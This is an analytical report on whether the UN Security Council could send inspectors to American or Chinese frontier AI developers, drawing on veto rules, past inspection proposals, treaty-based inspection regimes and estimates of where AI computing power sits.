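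Governments have recently tried to revive the duty. When Russia vetoed a draft condemning its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Norway argued that Russia, as a party to the dispute, should have abstained in keeping with the spirit of the Charter. In the Pact for the Future, a September 2024 declaration, UN members promised to follow the Charter's voting rules and named Article 27(3). A government that wanted the United States to abstain could cite that promise. But the Pact does not settle who decides whether a dispute exists, and it cannot extend the duty to Chapter VII.

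### Could an order escape the veto?

Either way round the veto might allow an investigation, but it seems that neither would let investigators force their way into a laboratory, because a permanent member can veto an order giving them that power. There may be one exception.

The Council's 2013 order to Syria was binding even though it did not invoke Chapter VII, and the sponsor of a resolution could try the same approach with the United States. The sponsor would present the case as a dispute, place the resolution under Chapter VI, word the demand for access as a binding decision and insist that the United States abstain. If the other permanent members did not object, the United States would face an order it had no right to veto.

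The United States would have good answers. It could deny that there was a dispute, as France and Britain did in 1946, and vote against the draft. It could argue that an order to open private laboratories went beyond Chapter VI, which mainly concerns helping parties settle disputes. It could also object under Article 2(7) that the matter was domestic. The sponsor's clearest reply to that objection would be the article's exception for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, but it would have given up that reply by avoiding Chapter VII.

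Even if the sponsor won all these arguments, the United States could refuse to let the inspectors in. The Council would have to authorize any sanctions or use of force in response under Chapter VII, where a party to a dispute may vote, so the United States could veto them. The proposed route might create a legal duty, and perhaps some political embarrassment, but the Council could not enforce that duty.

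### Could other countries change the rules?

Other countries cannot remove the veto by outvoting its holders. Under Article 108, two-thirds of the General Assembly must adopt an amendment to the Charter, and two-thirds of UN members (129 of 193), including all five permanent members, must then ratify it. An amendment allowing the inspection of permanent members would not take effect if the United States alone did not ratify it. Article 109 provides for a conference to review the whole Charter, but any changes it proposed would need the same ratifications.

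The rule for amending the UN Charter protects a permanent member even better than the veto does. A member has to cast a veto in front of the other members, but its government or legislature can block an amendment by not ratifying it.

The voting rules can be amended when the permanent members agree. In December 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from eleven members to fifteen and raise the required votes from seven to nine. The change took effect in August 1965 and left the veto in place. The permanent members can also agree to limit the effect of their vetoes for a particular purpose, as they did with snapback, which allows lifted sanctions to return without a new vote to impose them. Either way, a permanent member has to consent before it loses any of its protection.

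*The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes* (James, 2023) shows that the scope of the veto, and even the number of countries that would hold it, remained open until the last days of the negotiations in 1945. Changing the veto now would be much harder, particularly for the United States, where the president normally needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty. James recounts that the treaty creating the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, won a majority in the Senate but fell well short of two-thirds, even though every member of the League's Council would have had a veto.

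## What happened when inspection of a permanent member was proposed?

The Charter lets a permanent member block an inspection of itself but doesn't oblige it to. The best evidence of how these governments would vote comes from past proposals for such inspections. There have been at least five since 1946. The United States made three of them and Russia made two, usually during a dispute with the other. All five failed, though the Soviet Union vetoed only two of them in the Council.

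### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. The UN had just set up a twelve-member Atomic Energy Commission to find ways of confining atomic energy to peaceful uses. On 14 June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the commission under which an international authority would inspect atomic work everywhere. The authority would also have the exclusive right to do research on atomic explosives, according to an American government summary in ICAAD's archive of nuclear documents. Baruch had added specific penalties for violators, which no permanent member could veto, according to a history from the Y-12 National Security Complex, the Tennessee plant then enriching uranium for American bombs.

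States would have joined the scheme by treaty, so the Council would not have created the inspectorate. The ban on vetoes would have applied to Council votes on punishing violations. Without it, a permanent member that accepted inspection and was caught cheating could have vetoed its own punishment.

Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied with his own plan. It proposed a treaty that would ban the use and production of atomic weapons and require states to destroy all stocks within three months of ratifying it. Only the United States had atomic weapons at the time. The Soviet Union also insisted on keeping its veto over any system of control.

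Soviet officials soon saw that this looked like opposition to inspection as such. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on papers from Stalin's files, describes an October 1946 letter in which Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the delegation, warned that this weakened the Soviet position. In November Stalin approved a proposal by Vyacheslav Molotov, his foreign minister, for permanent international control with special inspection bodies "in the Security Council system". By the end of the year both governments officially favoured inspection but disagreed about who would be in charge of it. A system inside the Council would have let the Soviet Union veto any action on the inspectors' findings.

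Baruch wanted a quick yes-or-no vote on his plan, but most of the Atomic Energy Commission did not, and he had to accept a Canadian compromise to approve it only in principle, according to Time's *Atomic Age*. The Harvard Crimson's *Formula for U.S. Atomic Control Approved* (1946) reports that ten members did so on 20 December, with Poland abstaining and Gromyko withdrawing from the discussion in protest. On 30 December the Commission adopted its full report to the Security Council by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The New York Herald Tribune's story on the vote, which Columbia Journalism School's *1946* reproduces, called the ban on vetoing punishments a crucial recommendation.

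Gromyko spoke against the report before the vote. *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946), a cable the delegation sent home that evening, lists his main objections. He argued that the report did not place the control system inside the Security Council, that its proposals on the veto amounted to revising the Charter, and that a decision to prohibit atomic weapons should have come first. The objection about the Charter mainly showed that the Soviet Union did not want to give up its veto, since an arrangement like snapback could have limited the veto without an amendment.

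The Commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In March 1947 the Council asked for a second report, and the debate went on into 1948 without result.

Historians give several reasons for the failure. The Department of Energy's *International Control* stresses that the Soviet Union refused to give up its veto and complained that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a fuller version of the same history, adds that the United States would not give up its bombs until adequate controls existed, because its army was demobilising while Soviet troops seemed to threaten eastern Europe. Time also blamed Baruch's manner, writing that he took the slightest suggestion of a change as an outrage. According to a parliamentary paper in the National Library of New Zealand, Soviet delegates later objected that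 the United States would dominate the proposed agency because it could always count on a majority there.

More tactful diplomacy would probably not have saved the plan. In August 1945, Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb. Forty years after the talks, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up American weapons either. This is one participant's memory, but both countries kept working on bombs throughout the negotiations.

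The dispute over sequence could easily return with AI. A country that was well ahead would want reliable inspection before it gave up anything, while the country behind would want the leader to stop first.

### Germ warfare in Korea, 1952

In 1952 the United States asked for an investigation of charges against its own side. Communist governments were charging that UN forces in Korea, which an American general commanded, had used biological weapons. On 18 June the Soviet representative, Yakov Malik, who was also the Council's president that month, proposed that the Council call on all states to join the 1925 Geneva Protocol, a treaty against germ warfare that the United States had not joined. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the episode, the United States wanted to seize the initiative because the charges had been a propaganda success.

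Two days after Malik's proposal, the United States offered a draft asking the International Committee of the Red Cross to investigate the alleged bacteriological warfare. The draft would have let the Red Cross choose scientists of international reputation to help it, and would have had it report to the Council (UN Security Council, *Question of Request for Investigation of Alleged Bacteriological Warfare*, 1952). According to *Time*, the American delegate, Ernest Gross, challenged Moscow to use an impartial investigation to show that the United States was lying.

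The Soviet Union first asked the Council, without success, to invite China's communist government and North Korea to the discussion. On 26 June the Council rejected Malik's draft on the Geneva Protocol. He then refused to take further part in the debate, and on 3 July the Soviet Union vetoed the American draft calling for an investigation. A vote against a draft counts as a veto only when the draft has enough support to pass, so at least seven of the eleven members must have voted for it. On 9 July the Soviet Union cast its fiftieth veto against a second American draft, which condemned the spreading of false charges.

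So a permanent member has asked the Council to have its own conduct investigated. But the offer required fairly little of the United States, because the Red Cross would have had to look for most of its evidence in North Korea and China, where the alleged attacks took place. It would have had much less reason to enter American weapons laboratories. The Soviet request for invitations was also more than a stalling tactic, since the Council was discussing an investigation on the territory of two governments that had no seat on it.

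### An Arctic inspection zone, 1958

The next American proposal did involve Soviet territory. In April 1958 the Soviet Union complained to the Council that American bombers carrying nuclear weapons were flying towards its borders. The United States responded with a draft resolution for an Arctic zone of international inspection to guard both sides against surprise attack. The United States, Britain, France and Canada had first proposed the idea to the Soviet Union in August 1957. *Memorandum From Walmsley (IO) to Herter*, a State Department paper, set out possible wordings for the Council, one of which mentioned aerial and ground inspection.

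The draft would not have sent anyone to the Arctic straight away. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles said he hoped the Soviet Union would begin technical talks with the other interested states. On 2 May ten members voted for the draft and the Soviet Union vetoed it.

The UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1958) contains the exchange that followed. Henry Cabot Lodge, for the United States, said that inspection would have dealt with the very danger the Soviet Union was complaining about, so the Soviet refusal proved that the complaint was insincere. Arkady Sobolev, for the Soviet Union, called the inspection draft propaganda and pointed out that everyone had known the result long before the vote. The Council then voted nine to one, with Sweden abstaining, to reject a Soviet draft asking the United States to stop the flights.

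Sobolev's remark is a warning about all of these cases. A government that expects its rival to refuse can offer inspection at very little risk, so the American offers of the 1950s are weak evidence that the United States would have let inspectors in if the Soviet Union had accepted.

### Russia's complaint against the United States and Ukraine, 2022

The 2022 proposal was based on Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention. Under that article, a party that believes another is violating the convention may complain to the Security Council, and every party undertakes to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. The United States had therefore already promised to cooperate with a Council investigation of its own conduct. But the convention does not say what such an investigation would involve, and nobody had tried to start one before.

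Soon after invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia claimed to have found evidence that the United States was funding military biological programmes in Ukrainian laboratories. According to an Associated Press report in the Las Vegas Sun, Ukraine owns and runs the laboratories, and their American funding comes from an outbreak-prevention programme that grew out of work in the 1990s to dismantle the Soviet Union's weapons. Independent scientists disputed Russia's claim. A senior UN disarmament official told the Council on 27 October that the organisation knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine, according to the United Nations. Russia replied that the UN was relying on Ukraine's own declarations and had no means of checking them. Russia was right about this weakness in the Biological Weapons Convention, but it was not evidence of a violation.

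Russia had already taken its claims to a special meeting of the convention's parties in Geneva in September. Arms Control Law's *Russia's apoplexy over biological research* (2022) reports that a large majority of participating states rejected the claims, but the meeting required consensus and so reached no conclusion. On 24 October Russia submitted its complaint to the Council, with more than 300 pages of material and a draft resolution.

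The draft would have created a commission of all fifteen Council members to investigate the complaint and report by 30 November. Russia and the United States would both have sat on it, but Ukraine would not, because it had no seat on the Council. The draft did not explain how the commission would operate (Quinn, *Russia Loses Bid for UN Probe of Ukraine, United States*, 2022). Some members asked Russia to spell out the commission's mandate, structure and methods, because the first investigation under Article VI would set a precedent. Russia held two rounds of negotiations and then put its original text to the vote (Security Council Report, *Ukraine*, 2022).

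Even if the draft had passed, probably no one would have inspected an American laboratory. The only hint of visits came when Russia's ambassador spoke of "dispatching" the commission. Arms Control Law argues that a UN team could not have entered Ukraine without Kyiv's permission. Nothing in the UN's published summary of the terms would have required either country to open a site. The commission looks more like a monitoring body than like the inspectorates the Council imposed on Iraq.

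#### Why the draft failed

On 2 November Russia and China voted for the draft; France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it; and the ten elected members abstained. The draft needed nine votes and got two. It would have failed even if the three Western governments had abstained, so their opposition does not count as a veto.

If seven of the elected members had joined Russia and China, the draft would have had nine votes in favour, and the three negative votes would most likely have been vetoes. Security Council Report treated the draft as non-procedural, and the great powers had said in the San Francisco Statement that the veto covers investigations. Arms Control Law argues that the matter was procedural, so the commission would still have been created. It relies on the president's announcement that the draft had failed "to obtain the required number of votes", which did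 not attribute the failure to a permanent member's negative vote. But a non-procedural draft with only two supporters would also have fallen short of the required number, so the wording does not settle the question.

The elected members abstained together instead of voting no. As Arms Control Law points out, this ensured that the draft would fail whatever the permanent members did. It also spared the three Western governments from having to veto an investigation.

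The United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance of Biological Weapons* (2022) summarises the explanations that most of the abstaining members gave. Mexico argued that Article VI requires the accuser to provide evidence before the Council takes the next step, and that Russia had not done so. It added that no commission could be set up and report in 28 days. Ghana wanted a "compelling prima facie case" first. Ireland found the proposed investigation neither justifiable nor useful, and Albania called the claims unsubstantiated. The United Arab Emirates wanted broad agreement on what should trigger an investigation and how one should work. India and Brazil both called for a binding system of verification, which the convention still lacks.

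Before the vote, Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, complained that Western governments offered only "the old talking points", according to the meeting record of the UN Security Council (2022). China said that Russia's questions had gone unanswered in Geneva and that its request was reasonable, but did not endorse the accusations. Arms Control Law suggests that China may have had a more practical motive, because a precedent for commissions made up of Council members would have given it a place on any future commission, including one investigating China.

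#### Should Russia or the United States have abstained?

The duty to abstain had a stronger case here than in most votes. One party to a treaty had formally accused another of breaking it, which looks like a dispute rather than a general situation, and Russia's draft did not invoke Chapter VII. Yet the UN's summary of the meeting does not record anyone arguing that Russia or the United States should abstain.

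Norway, which had made that argument about Russia in February, came closest to making it in November. It said it was "deeply problematic" that the country making the complaint had also written the resolution, but did not say that either country had lost its vote. Applying the rule would not have changed the result. If Russia and the United States had both abstained, China would have been the only member in favour, and Britain and France would still have voted against.

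#### A poor test of the Council

Lentzos writes in *Biological weapon allegations* that Council members found Russia's evidence unconvincing and voted against the proposal. Most of the speeches support the first claim, but only three members voted against it, and several of the others left open the possibility of supporting a better case. Kenya said that any credible allegation about weapons of mass destruction deserved to be taken seriously. Gabon, which had called for an impartial inquiry a week earlier, abstained.

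The vote is therefore a poor guide to how the Council would treat a credible accusation. If a government produced internal records showing that an American company had secretly trained a dangerous AI system, and proposed a commission with a clear mandate and enough time to work, Mexico's and Ghana's objections would mostly no longer apply, and the draft might well get nine votes. The United States would then have to choose between accepting the investigation and vetoing it in public. It avoided that choice in 2022 because Russia's evidence was weak.

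Such records would be hard to get, however. Russia had seized documents in occupied territory and still could not persuade more than one other member. The best evidence of a secret training run would be inside the data centre, where investigators could not look until the Council had decided to send them. No AI treaty has an equivalent of Article VI either, so the United States has not promised to cooperate with an investigation of its AI companies.

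### The Nord Stream draft, 2023

In September 2022 explosions damaged the Nord Stream pipelines, which were built to carry Russian gas under the Baltic Sea to Germany. Russia suggested that the United States was involved. On 27 March 2023 the Council voted on a Russian draft asking the UN Secretary-General to set up an independent international commission to find out who was responsible. Russia, China and Brazil voted in favour, and the other twelve members, including the United States, abstained. Several of the abstaining members preferred to wait for the investigations that Denmark, Germany and Sweden had already begun.

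This was only loosely a proposal to inspect a permanent member, because the draft did not name the United States as a suspect or require it to admit anyone. The draft failed with no votes against it. The United States could abstain rather than veto it because Russia was six votes short of the number needed to pass it.

A Russian veto in July 2015 suggests that a permanent member would block a proposal to inspect it, even if the other members had enough votes to pass it. Russia vetoed an international tribunal on the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting the government. Eleven members voted for the tribunal and three abstained, according to Security Council Report. The comparison is imperfect because a tribunal tries suspects rather than inspecting sites, but Russia had good reason to fear where the evidence would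 lead.

China's likely behaviour is harder to judge from these cases. The People's Republic took over China's seat only in 1971, and it voted for both later proposals, which were directed at other countries. None of the five proposals would have opened its own laboratories to inspection.

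## On what terms have permanent members let outside inspectors in?

None of those five proposals led to an inspection, but international officials have entered permanent members' facilities many times. UN delegates have toured a nuclear reactor in the United States, and international inspectors worked for years at the plants where the United States and Russia destroyed their chemical weapons. The host government had always agreed in advance, either to the visit or to a treaty that allowed inspections.

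### The 1540 Committee in Washington, Beijing and London

The Security Council created the 1540 Committee in 2004 to monitor how states carry out Resolution 1540, which obliges them to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors. All fifteen Council members sit on the committee, and a small group of experts assists them. At first the committee relied on reports from governments and on published laws, but a UN review in 2009 suggested that it would learn more by visiting states. Its first formal visit was to the United States in September 2011, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Examines U.S. WMD Controls*.

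The United States issued the invitation on 22 December 2010 and proposed talks to settle the dates and terms. During the talks, the Council adopted Resolution 1977, which encouraged the committee to visit states at their invitation. On 7 July 2011 a committee member and some of the experts went to Washington to work out the arrangements. The visit ran from 12 to 16 September, nearly nine months after the invitation.

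The delegation met officials from eight government departments, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the White House. According to the UN 1540 Committee's *Information Note* on the visit, every delegate received clearance for several closely controlled sites, including a nuclear research reactor and biological laboratories. They talked freely with the staff and saw security measures ranging from perimeter protection to the treatment of dangerous by-products. One stop was a mock laboratory at the National Institutes of Health, where staff train for work with the most dangerous pathogens, so the delegates could not see there how the United States guards real samples.

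In the same note, the UN 1540 Committee described the visit as "neither an inspection, nor simply an endeavour to collect information". American officials answered questions about their difficulties and plans, and asked the visitors about the committee's work. One aim of the visit was a "mutually agreed report", so the United States could object to any finding it disliked. Simon Limage, a State Department official, said the United States wished to highlight four kinds of control: accounting for dangerous materials, protecting them, policing borders and restricting exports.

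The committee went to learn how a cooperative government worked, not to test its claims. Its conclusions were mostly complimentary, though it observed that federal, state and local authorities struggled to work together. It advised future teams to bring more people, prepare more thoroughly and learn more about the host's legal system beforehand. It did not complain about access, which is usually inspectors' main complaint when a host is hiding something.

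The committee's visit to China on 23 and 24 October 2014 was shorter. Oh Joon, the South Korean ambassador who chaired the committee, led a delegation of one other committee member, from Chad, and three experts. In Beijing they met a deputy foreign minister and held working sessions with the Ministry of Commerce, the customs administration and people from universities and industry. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *China Hosts Visit by Security Council’s 1540 Committee, 23 to 24 October* names only one site, a free-trade zone at the port of Tianjin, where the delegation watched customs officers at work. China does not seem to have shown the committee a reactor or laboratories, as the United States had.

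Two weeks later the committee visited the United Kingdom. Tatham (2014), in *I encourage the Committee to continue to be bold in its ambitions*, called this its first visit there. The delegation spent the first two of its three days, 5 and 6 November, at conferences at Chatham House, a research institute, and King's College London. On 7 November it met officials at the Foreign Office and visited a Biosafety Level 4 laboratory, the highest grade of containment, used for pathogens such as Ebola. The UN 1540 Committee's *Information Note* on this visit records that the delegation observed the laboratory in operation and concentrated on the security of the pathogens and the staff. Britain gave the committee less time than the United States had, but let it into a laboratory that was probably more sensitive than the American mock-up.

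The governments also had different ideas of what the committee was for. At the UN Security Council's *7319th meeting* (2014), a few weeks after the visits, the American delegate called monitoring one of the committee's most important tasks. He meant keeping its tables of each country's laws and controls up to date, which does not require anyone to enter a facility. The Chinese delegate defined the committee's main work as collecting reports, compiling good practices and promoting assistance, and did not mention monitoring. He called the visit an exchange of views "with satisfying results". China apparently saw the committee more as an adviser than as a supervisor, which may explain why it showed the visitors a port.

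### Visits about counter-terrorism

Visits by invitation are much more common in the Council's counter-terrorism work. The Counter-Terrorism Committee, which also consists of all fifteen Council members, monitors how states carry out Resolution 1373, adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its expert staff, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED), had made 205 visits to 119 states by September 2024, according to the Committee's *Assessments*. A few of these took place partly online during the COVID-19 pandemic. CTED has made more visits since then, including one to Jamaica in June 2026, according to the Committee's *Assessment Visit* page.

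Each year the committee lists states to visit, but CTED must then ask each government for its consent. In a report forwarded with *Letter dated 5 February 2020 from the Chair* (Baati, 2020), CTED complained that some governments consented so late that it had to postpone their visits to the following year. A government that did not want visitors could presumably delay deliberately instead of refusing.

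The government also has a say in the report. The UN Counter-Terrorism Committee sets out the procedure:

- CTED gives the committee its preliminary findings within two weeks of the visit, with the visited state present.
- It sends the state a full draft within 45 days, and the state has 30 days to comment.
- CTED considers the comments and passes the draft to the committee, whose members may amend it before adopting it.
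- The state then has 30 days to name anything it wants to keep out of the version that goes to other UN bodies.

A permanent member has the added advantage of always sitting on the committee that adopts the report. The Council's committees normally decide by consensus, so a permanent member could probably hold up a report on itself even after CTED had rejected its comments.

At least three permanent members have accepted these visits. CTED visited Russia in October 2012 and met officials from the executive and law enforcement agencies, according to *UN Counter-Terrorism Committee mission to the Russian Federation* (2012) by EAG, a regional anti-money-laundering body that took part. The first official assessment of the United States began on 30 April 2019, according to a State Department notice reposted on the blog Winbratech (2019). That was almost eighteen years after the attacks that led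 the Council to create the committee.

CTED spent five days in the United Kingdom in October 2019 on a follow-up visit. The UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *CTED conducts follow-up visit to UK on behalf of Counter-Terrorism Committee* lists discussions on terrorist financing, border control, drones and far-right terrorism, as well as meetings with local authorities and civil society groups.

It is less clear whether China or France has hosted an assessment. China's assistant foreign minister met the head of CTED in August 2024 and discussed cooperation in general terms (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Miao Deyu Meets with Executive Director of CTED*, 2024), but the meeting was not an assessment of China.

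Governments have good reasons to accept a visit on these terms. The report that Baati forwarded mentions that some see it as a free audit, and a poorer country may get technical help afterwards. The experts mostly examine laws, institutions and procedures, which governments are less anxious to hide than weapons designs.

A Council body could visit an American or Chinese AI developer in much the same way. The government would issue the invitation, presumably with the company's agreement, and the delegates might see how the company protects its model weights or tests a model before release. Other countries could learn from that, as the 1540 Committee hoped they would from its visit to Washington. But delegates who saw only the agreed sites could not establish that the company has no undeclared data centre, and they would have no right to examine the training records there.

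### Nuclear inspections by voluntary offer

Inspectors have firmer rights under a treaty, but the permanent members accepted far less inspection of their nuclear material than they asked of everyone else. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear material. It places no such duty on the five countries it recognises as nuclear-weapon states, which are also the five permanent members of the Council.

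During the negotiations, countries such as West Germany and Japan worried that inspections would burden their nuclear industries and expose commercial secrets while their American and British competitors escaped. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson tried to reassure them by offering to open American nuclear facilities to the IAEA, except those with direct national security significance. Britain made a similar offer. All five nuclear-weapon states signed voluntary-offer agreements, which came into force between 1978 and 1989.

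Under such an agreement, the government decides which facilities or material to offer, and the IAEA chooses what to inspect from these. The government is legally obliged to allow inspection of whatever the IAEA chooses, but it still controls what is on offer. The United States, for example, may remove a facility from its list when it sees fit. China and Russia have offered far fewer facilities than the United States. The IAEA inspects only a few of the facilities on offer, partly because its budget is limited and partly because there is little point in checking whether a country that openly has nuclear weapons is diverting fuel to make them.

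A voluntary-offer agreement for AI would have the same weakness. The United States could list the commercial data centres of its largest companies and leave out any that did military work, and China could do the same. Inspectors might confirm what was happening at the listed sites, but a government that wanted to train a forbidden model would do it somewhere else. The arrangement would better suit Johnson's original purpose of persuading other countries that they would not bear the burdens of inspection alone.

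### Chemical weapons inspections

The permanent members accepted much more under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. All five have joined it, and it has no separate category for great powers. The United States declared a stockpile of nearly 28,000 tonnes and Russia one of about 40,000 tonnes. OPCW inspectors monitored the destruction of both on site, until Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023. China declared no stockpile, but it has admitted inspectors to former production facilities and to places where Japan is destroying chemical weapons that the Japanese army abandoned in China during the Second World War.

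The OPCW also inspects civilian chemical plants in all five countries to check that they are not making weapons. Governments must declare the relevant plants, and the OPCW chooses which ones to inspect. It must give five days' notice before inspecting ordinary plants, which do not handle the chemicals of greatest concern. It may inspect at most twenty of these plants a year in any one country, though China and the United States each have hundreds. These limits make inspections bearable for industry, but most plants will probably go years without being inspected.

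The United States added its own limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which lets the President refuse a request to inspect any American facility if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. Such a refusal could break international law, because a domestic law does not release the United States from its duties under the convention, but it would still keep the inspectors out. The act also forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories outside the country. If a company refuses entry, the government needs a warrant, because the American constitution protects private premises against unreasonable searches. AI companies would have the same protection.

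### The inspection that nobody has requested

Whether a state can refuse matters most for challenge inspections. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member may request one at any site in another member's territory, declared or not, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop a request it considers frivolous, abusive or outside the convention's scope, but only by a three-quarters majority and within twelve hours. Neither the requesting state nor the state to be inspected takes part in that decision. The United States and China have therefore already agreed, for chemical weapons, to inspections of themselves that they could not veto.

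No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention came into force. Britain had an obvious occasion to do so in 2018, after someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, with a nerve agent in Salisbury. Britain invited in OPCW experts, who confirmed its identification of the chemical. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility and had announced only months before that it had destroyed the last of its chemical weapons stockpile. Yet neither Britain nor any of its allies requested a challenge inspection of a Russian laboratory.

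Several things may explain this caution. An accuser whose suspicions come from spies may have to reveal what the spies know to name the right building. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim to be innocent and demand an inspection in return. The accused may also have time to clean up, because it has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. Once they are inside, it is allowed to cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to answer the accusation in some other way.

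An AI treaty would need different rules. Chemical residues can survive a hurried clean-up, but a developer could delete or move the records of a training run in much less than 108 hours. Logging off the computers would also defeat the purpose of the visit, because the inspectors would be there to examine them. Even with better rules, the history of chemical weapons inspections suggests that governments might hesitate to request challenge inspections of AI developers.

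Governments have used routine, reciprocal inspections much more. Under the 1987 treaty that eliminated US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, Soviet and later Russian inspectors monitored the gates of a privately owned rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah, for thirteen years. American inspectors did the same at a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia. They could check vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but they had no general right to enter the factory. China was not party to the treaty and has never accepted a comparable arrangement with the United States.

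### In what sense the Council "cannot" inspect

The permanent members have accepted duties through the Council. Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously under Chapter VII, binds them along with every other state. But they gave the committee that oversees it no right to enter their territory, and in 2011 they endorsed visits only by invitation. Council bodies have visited the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom only at those governments' invitation.

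The Council cannot send inspectors to American or Chinese AI developers against their government's wishes. However, OPCW inspectors have inspected sensitive sites in both countries under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose obligations both governments accepted. A state can leave the convention on 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, whereas no state can withdraw from a Council order. The United States and China have accepted no comparable obligation for AI, so for now a UN official could enter one of their data centres only by invitation.

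## How much of the most advanced AI is under American and Chinese control?

The American and Chinese vetoes protect frontier AI from inspection only where the United States and China control it. Neither veto would automatically keep inspectors away from equally good models built by companies in Brazil or Japan. The argument's third premise, that American and Chinese companies develop most frontier AI, therefore has to be checked against the figures.

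No single figure can measure American and Chinese control of the most advanced AI, because the developer, the data centre, the chips' owner and the chips' maker can all be in different countries. For example, OpenAI, an American developer, will run its models in a data centre now under construction in Abu Dhabi, on chips that an Emirati company probably owns and a Taiwanese company probably made. The American, Emirati and Taiwanese governments will each have some control over the work, but only the United States has a veto on the Security Council.

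### The developers

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI are five of the world's top frontier AI developers, and all five are American companies or parts of them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each was using at the end of 2025. Of the five, OpenAI was using the most, equivalent to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, though the figure could be from 1.25 to 2.2 million. SpaceXAI was using the least, equivalent to about 615,000.

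Epoch AI made no such estimates for Chinese developers. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China's six leading AI firms have about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. It still places the United States and China far ahead of everyone else.

Google DeepMind complicates this a little because its headquarters are in London. Its parent company is American and owns most of the chips it uses, but inspectors who wanted to interview its senior researchers would often have to do so in Britain, which also has a veto.

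The United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models, according to the August 2026 version of a chart by Dror Poleg, which uses Epoch AI's database of notable models. Developers elsewhere, of which Mistral in France is probably the best known, share the small remainder. When the database links a model to more than one country, the chart splits it equally between them, so some of Google DeepMind's work may count as British. The chart also measures computing power rather than how good the models are, and a clever developer can do more with less.

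### The data centres

Epoch AI also uses customs records and domestic production figures to estimate where the world's AI chips have gone. In October 2026 it reported that 72% of the computing power added since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the European Union's share at less than 5%. It also finds that Europe's publicly reported major AI data centres together appear to contain less computing power than one site that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana.

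An older estimate by Epoch AI, for May 2025, put China's share at 15%. That figure came from a list of known computing clusters rather than from trade data, so the difference doesn't show that China's share has fallen. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same kind of cluster data, treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little information is public.

The five largest known AI data centres are all in the United States. The table shows these five, from Epoch AI's newest list, and two Asian sites for comparison, from Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* and *Huawei Horinger*.

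| Data centre | Country | Owner of the chips | Power for computing (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | United States | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | United States | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | United States | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | United States | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | United States | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |
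| DayOne Nusajaya | Malaysia | Unknown | 473 | 584,000 |
| Huawei Horinger | China | Huawei | 170 | 81,000 |

Colossus 2 has about eighteen times the computing power of Horinger, and even the Malaysian site has about seven times as much. However, Horinger may not be the largest data centre in China, because Epoch AI's list may miss more than half of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the list covers 45%, with a plausible range of 30% to 78%, which is well above the 15% that Koopmanschap and Barten reported.

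The gaps are probably larger outside the United States. Epoch AI's analysts look in satellite images for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations, then check what they find against building and air-quality permits. Many American local governments publish these permits online, but in much of the world the analysts have less information. In China, substations are often inside buildings, which makes them harder to recognise. Sites below 100 megawatts are easy to miss anywhere, and together they could have a great deal of computing power.

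Even so, finding the missing buildings would probably not change the national shares much, because the customs estimate counts chips, including those in data centres missing from the list. Smuggled chips are the main exception. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Some of this smuggling leaves traces in trade records. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

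### The owners

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter. The full American share must be higher, because the five do not include SpaceXAI or smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5%, or roughly a million H100-equivalents. OpenAI alone was probably using more than that. The Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and any computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. Adding Epoch AI's middle estimate for smuggling, 660,000 H100-equivalents, would raise China's share to about 8%, and its highest estimate would raise it to about 13%.

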